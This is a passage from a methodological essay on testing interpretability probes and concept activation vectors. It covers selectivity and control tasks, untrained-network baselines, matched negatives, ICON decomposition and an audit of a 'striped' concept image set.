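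Pimentel and colleagues applied the measure to BERT, using probes that label each word's part of speech. The baseline was a fixed vector for each word, which ignores the rest of the sentence. BERT's activations gave a higher estimate than this baseline in only five of 11 languages, and never by more than 9% of the total uncertainty. Although the probe's results looked impressive on their own, BERT's activations added little to what can be predicted from the word alone.

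### Compare with an untrained network

The untrained baseline uses the same architecture with random starting weights. Hermann and Lampinen's colour probes had perfect accuracy on such networks, so high accuracy for "red" is weak evidence that a network learned the colour in training. This control requires running the images through one more network. It can't expose a confound that the trained network learned. Training may improve the representation of lawns as much as that of horses, so a "horse" probe that has learned to detect lawns could also beat the baseline.

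Probes that differ little in accuracy can also differ more in how they succeed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found this with ELMo, an early language model. They trained linear probes to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech, and compared ELMo's two layers with a version of the model whose context-processing part was untrained.

| Activations | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Selectivity |
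|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The random labels in the third column come from a control task. Hewitt and Liang assigned each distinct word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising the one given to each word. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random ones.

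A probe on the second layer was hardly more accurate than one on the untrained version, but its selectivity was 11 points higher. Hewitt and Liang interpret this as a sign that the probe relies less on word identity there. The type of probe affected selectivity even more than the layer did. On the first layer, a probe with its own hidden layer was 97.3% accurate on the real labels and 92.8% on the random ones, a selectivity of only 4.5 points.

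### Random labels for pictures

Selectivity has become a standard control, but high selectivity is weaker evidence for image probes than Barez and colleagues suggest. They describe it as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

If words are given random labels, a probe can memorise the label of "dog" and use it when "dog" appears again in the test sentences. Photographs don't usually recur in this way. If an analyst shuffles the labels of 240 different photographs, the test photographs are all new, so even a probe that has memorised its training set will average 50%. Shuffling can still reveal near-identical pictures in the training and test sets, and repeating it shows how far accuracy varies from 50% by chance. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) averages ten such repetitions.

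Ordinary shuffling breaks the labels' link to the confound as well as to the concept. In the invented set, a probe that detects only outdoor scenes scores 80% with the real labels and 50% with shuffled ones. Its selectivity of 30 points looks excellent, even though the probe does not detect stripes.

A better version shuffles the labels within each level of the confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for language models. Its probes predict whether a state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when copied into a direct answer. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe might learn only where a state came from. The paper therefore shuffles the labels separately at each position. All 50 probes in the main comparison still did better on the real labels, by an average of 0.284 AUC in one model and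 0.263 in the other.

For the "striped" set, the analyst would shuffle the labels separately within the outdoor and indoor pictures. The outdoor-only probe still scores 80% on the shuffled labels, so its selectivity falls to zero. A probe that detects stripes perfectly scores 95% on the real labels, because a tenth of the negatives show stripes, and keeps a selectivity of 15 points. This control needs only the scene labels and a few more training runs. Like matching, it works only for confounds the analyst has recorded.

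### The dispute over selectivity

Pimentel and colleagues agree that probes need baselines but object to Hewitt and Liang's control task. The best solution to that task is a lookup table, so maximising selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues argue that memorising words is part of knowing a language, and that there is no reason to penalise probes for it.

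Their deeper objection is to Hewitt and Liang's starting question, whether the representation contains the structure or the probe has merely learned the task. They see no difference between the two in information terms. The network's processing can't add information about the label, so a layer holds at most as much of it as the input did. A perfect probe would therefore reveal facts about the language and none about the network. Similarly, with enough capacity and training data, an image probe could detect stripes from the raw pixels.

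This argument is sound, but it counts against unlimited probes more than against controls. CAV users want to know whether a concept lies along a direction that later layers can easily use, which is a question about how accessible the information is. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this interpretation of probing and call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction, but don't attempt one.

Others have questioned selectivity as a measure. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that comparing the real task with the control task has a small error only when the probe fits both about equally well. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe that was 74% accurate on random labels. That would have made it the least selective probe in the study, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Selectivity is safest for comparing layers or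 networks with the same kind of probe. Image probes are nearly always linear, so researchers seldom have to choose between kinds.

### Checks on the finished vector

The most useful check after training is to test the probe on pictures from another source. If a "striped" probe trained on textures can't tell striped shirts from plain ones, it has learned something specific to the texture pictures. The analyst should report the AUC along with the accuracy, since the probe's threshold may not carry over to the new source. The test needs a second labelled set, though 100 pictures are enough to detect a large failure. It won't detect a confound that both sources share. Replacing backgrounds and mapping which parts of a picture contribute to the probe's score, as Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues did, can expose some of these shared confounds.

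With two labelled sources, the analyst can also train a CAV on each and compare the two CAVs. This comparison needs a baseline, which is how much CAVs trained on separate halves of one source differ.

Similarity matrices show how the CAVs for many concepts relate. Nicolson and colleagues recommend training several CAVs per concept, averaging the cosines for every pair of concepts and checking for expected relationships. Researchers should write down their expectations before computing the matrix, because almost any pattern can look sensible afterwards. The matrix takes little compute once the CAVs exist, but the choice of negatives alone can produce both positive and negative cosines, so a surprising value is a reason to look at the images but seldom explains the cause.

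Nicolson and colleagues also recommend using several layers, and their results show that the choice of layer can change the conclusion. In a ResNet-50, "striped" probes were over 96% accurate at every layer tested, but stripes appeared to count towards "tiger" and "leopard" at one late layer and to make no difference at the earlier layers. In one of their synthetic networks, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on a class at one layer and a negative influence at the next.

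They explain this with a condition for two CAVs to have the same effect. Let $f$ be the part of the network between two layers, $a$ the activations in the earlier one, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ the CAVs. Then

$$f(a+v_1)=f(a)+v_2$$

must hold for every input. They prove that this requires $f$ to be a linear function plus one that repeats itself exactly every $v_1$, which a trained network is unlikely to satisfy. CAVs from different layers therefore test somewhat different things under one name.

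The disagreement between layers can be summarised as $|2s-1|$, where $s$ is the share of layers whose TCAV score lies above the average for random CAVs. The result is 1 if all layers agree on the direction and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.87 over 16 concepts and six classes in the ResNet-50, and 14% of the values were 0.5 or lower. These figures should be compared with a chance level above 0, since four layers that each pointed up or down at random would average 0.375. Even full agreement can't rule out a confound, because every layer is tested with the same probe images.

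### Assessing many concepts together

The checks so far take one concept or one pair at a time. ICON decomposition, which Rane and colleagues introduced in August 2026, divides a layer's variance among all the labelled concepts at once. Its inputs are the activations for a set of images and a table that gives every concept, and the class, for every image. After putting all of these on a common scale, the method has four steps:

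1. Find a weighted mix of activations and a weighted mix of concepts that vary together as strongly as possible.
2. Subtract what each mix explains and look for another pair. Stop when a new pair would add less than 1% to the association between activations and concepts.
3. Within each pair, rank the concepts by their squared weights. Credit the top concept with all the variance it explains in the activation mix, the next with whatever it adds, and so on.
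4. Add up each concept's credit over all pairs, and report what is left as unexplained.

The shares always add up to one, so they are comparable between layers:

$$\sum_k \text{importance}(c_k)+\text{unexplained share}=1$$

For example, a layer's single activation might have a correlation of 0.8 with a microscope lens and 0.6 with melanoma, while the lens and melanoma have a correlation of 0.6 with each other. Separately, the lens explains 64% of the activation's variance and melanoma explains 36%. ICON's ranking rule puts the lens first, so ICON attributes 64% to the lens and only the additional 2% to melanoma, leaving 34% unexplained. If the rule had put melanoma first, melanoma would have received 36% and the lens 30%.

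This rule works well when the network doesn't use most of the correlated concepts. In simulations with 90 networks, Rane and colleagues compared each method's scores with the true importance, on an error scale from 0 (perfect agreement) to 1 (no agreement). In two hidden layers, ICON's errors were 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best competing method. An error of 0.34 still means that ICON assigned about a third of the importance to the wrong concept. At the final output, a simpler regression method did slightly better than ICON, with an error of 0.14 against 0.15. ICON's error levelled off at about 250 images.

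The researchers also applied ICON to brain scans. A network distinguished frequent binge drinkers from people who reported never binge drinking with 60% accuracy, and at its output ICON gave sex the largest share of any concept. A linear probe also ranked sex highly, but it ranked the outcome and several health measures highly too. When the researchers retrained the network on a matched dataset, in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. This drop is good support for ICON's result.

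In the network that predicts age, the linear probe ranked employment status just below age, while ICON attributed 77% of the output's variance to age and less than 1% to the other concepts combined. Two independent checks found no sign that the network relied on any of the concepts that only the probe had ranked highly. However, employment status was one of the two concepts for which no balanced test set was possible.

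ICON assumes that the layer encodes concepts linearly, and it can only divide variance among the concepts in its table. If sex had been missing from the table, ICON could have attributed some of the variance due to sex to income or body weight. Unexplained variance can be a sign of missing concepts, but nonlinear encoding also adds to it. Most probe users would also have difficulty getting the table, because folders of striped textures and ImageNet photographs don't come with labels for scene, framing and colour.

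### Forcing the vectors apart

Orthogonalisation adjusts trained CAVs so that those for different concepts are perpendicular. The evidence for it is limited, because Erogullari and colleagues support their "necktie" result only with example pictures. Rane and colleagues think the technique treats one symptom without addressing the cause.

The method used to make two CAVs perpendicular affects the result, as the beard and necktie example shows. Suppose the two labels have a correlation of 0.5 and the network's own directions for beards and neckties are perpendicular. The "beard" CAV then has a weight of 1 on beards and 0.5 on neckties, and the "necktie" CAV has the reverse. Removing the "beard" CAV's component along the "necktie" CAV leaves beard and necktie weights in the ratio of 1 to −0.5. The new vector's cosine with the pure beard direction is still 0.89, so it is no closer to that direction,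 and it now points away from neckties. Rotating both original CAVs away from each other by the same amount until they are perpendicular would recover the two pure directions.

Orthogonalisation works only if the network itself keeps the concepts perpendicular. If the network represents beards and moustaches similarly because both are facial hair, orthogonalisation removes a real similarity. It is easy to apply, but it guarantees a clean similarity matrix, so an analyst who uses it cannot use that matrix as a check.

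### Networks with a known answer

All these controls examine a probe when the correct answer is unknown. In the caption experiment, Kim and colleagues could compare TCAV scores with an approximate answer, because each network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much it relied on the image. The TCAV scores for the image concept followed that accuracy.

The caption concepts may also have included colour, though, because shuffling the pixels outside the caption removes shapes but keeps colours. A shuffled cucumber picture is still mostly green, so a CAV for the caption "cucumber" may partly represent green unless its negatives are equally green. Using the same shuffled pictures without the caption as negatives would control for this.

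Kim and colleagues also gave 50 people saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that affect a network's output, and asked how important the image and the caption were to the network. Participants identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. They didn't see TCAV scores, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have understood those better.

Rane and colleagues applied the same idea to the microscope lens, measuring how much each network relied on it by how much accuracy the network lost when the lens was removed from the test images. The loss grew from 0.2 to 7.0 percentage points as the share of melanoma training images with a lens rose from 10% to 90%. At 40%, the loss was only about 1.3 points, so this is a demanding test for probes.

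A known-answer test takes the most compute of the controls here because it requires training several networks. It shows whether a method can work on this kind of data with clean concept images, but a separate probe with badly chosen images can still fail on the same network.

### When matching removes part of the concept

The main objection to matched negatives is that they can be matched too closely. Nicolson and colleagues argue that one shouldn't treat concepts like blue and sky as independent, because the sky is often blue.

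Suppose 70% of the "sky" positives and 10% of the negatives are mainly blue. Blue then has a weight of 0.6 in the CAV. Matching the two sets on colour would add seas, swimming pools and blue walls to the negatives and reduce that weight to zero. If the network recognises sky mostly by its colour, the matched CAV might miss the main feature the network uses. Pimentel and colleagues make the same objection about memorised words, that the control penalises something that is part of the skill.

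Whether blue should count as part of "sky" depends on what the analyst wants to claim. An analyst testing whether skies affect a class, however the network recognises them, should leave the colour in, but one claiming that the network represents sky as more than blueness has to take it out. It helps to ask whether a picture would still show the concept without the feature. A grey sky is still sky, so blue is typical of sky but not necessary. Repetition is part of "striped", because a single line is not a striped pattern. If the negative images are matched on repetition, the probe tests only whether it can tell stripes from other repeating patterns.

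Two dermatologists could disagree about whether uneven colour is part of irregular pigmentation or merely often accompanies it. More images won't settle the disagreement, but the analyst can test whether it affects the result by training one CAV with negatives matched for uneven colour and one with unmatched negatives. If the TCAV scores are 0.90 and 0.85, both experts can accept the conclusion. If they are 0.90 and 0.50, the conclusion depends on the disputed feature, and the paper should report two results. The experts should give their opinions before they see the scores.

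### Which control for which fault

| Fault | Control | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept appears in the negatives | Inspect the negatives | Confounds | Minutes to hours |
| Sets differ in resolution or framing | Draw both from one source | Confounds within that source | Labelling |
| Known confound | Matched negatives, or shuffling within its levels | Anything unlabelled | Labels and discarded images |
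| Unknown confound | Image pairs | Traces of editing | Editing, and few suitable concepts |
| Accuracy comes from the confound | Classifier that sees only the confound | The confound's share of the vector | One small model |
| Accuracy owes nothing to training | Untrained network | Confounds the network learned | One more run |
| CAV is specific to one source | Test on another source | Confounds common to both | A second labelled set |
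| Result is specific to one layer | Several layers | Faults in the images | Little |
| Score depends on the draw | Redraw and average | Every systematic fault | Computing time |
| Correlated concepts share the credit | ICON decomposition | Concepts missing from the list | Labels for every concept |

### An audit of one "striped" set

The Captum tutorial's set fails the source check because it compares 120 striped textures with 120 random ImageNet photographs. If, as assumed earlier, a pattern fills the frame in every positive and in 2% of the negatives, a classifier that uses only this feature is 99% accurate. Even perfect accuracy on this set would therefore not show that the probe had learned stripes.

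The simplest fix is to draw the negatives from the other 46 categories of the Describable Textures Dataset, which hold 5,520 pictures, so that the probe contrasts stripes with many other textures. If the negatives are only dots and meshes, each category has a weight of −0.5 in the relative CAV, and the CAV's cosine with the pure stripes direction is 0.82, assuming all the texture directions are perpendicular. With equal numbers of pictures from all 46 categories, each has a weight of about −0.02 and the cosine is 0.99 under the same assumption, so a network's response to any one of them hardly affects the score.

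If 120 negative images were drawn evenly across the categories, about five would come from "banded" and "lined", which also show parallel lines. The analyst has to remove these if they count as stripes. Otherwise, they are the most informative negatives in the set, and the analyst should add more. The analyst should also check the other categories, because woven cloth can have stripes.

The next test uses 60 photographs of striped objects and 60 of plain objects of the same kinds, such as shirts, cushions and awnings, but no zebras. An accuracy of 75% would be clearly better than guessing, because its standard error would be four percentage points. A result near 50% would mean that the CAV represents stripes only in close-ups, if at all, and the analyst shouldn't use it to explain photographs of zebras. If the probe passes, the analyst repeats the procedure with newly drawn negative images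 and at several layers before computing a TCAV score.

A paper that uses the set should report:

- the contrast, in one sentence, and any features whose status was in dispute
- the source of each set, the search terms or labels behind it, and a list of the files
- how many images the researchers inspected, and how many they removed and why
- how common each known confound is in each set
- any cropping, resizing, flipping or editing, and whether it applied to both sets
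- probe accuracy on held-out images and on another source, next to the confound-only and untrained baselines
- how they computed the CAV, at which layers, and from how many separately drawn negative sets
- how many other image sets they tried, since the most convincing of ten attempts is weaker evidence than a single planned one
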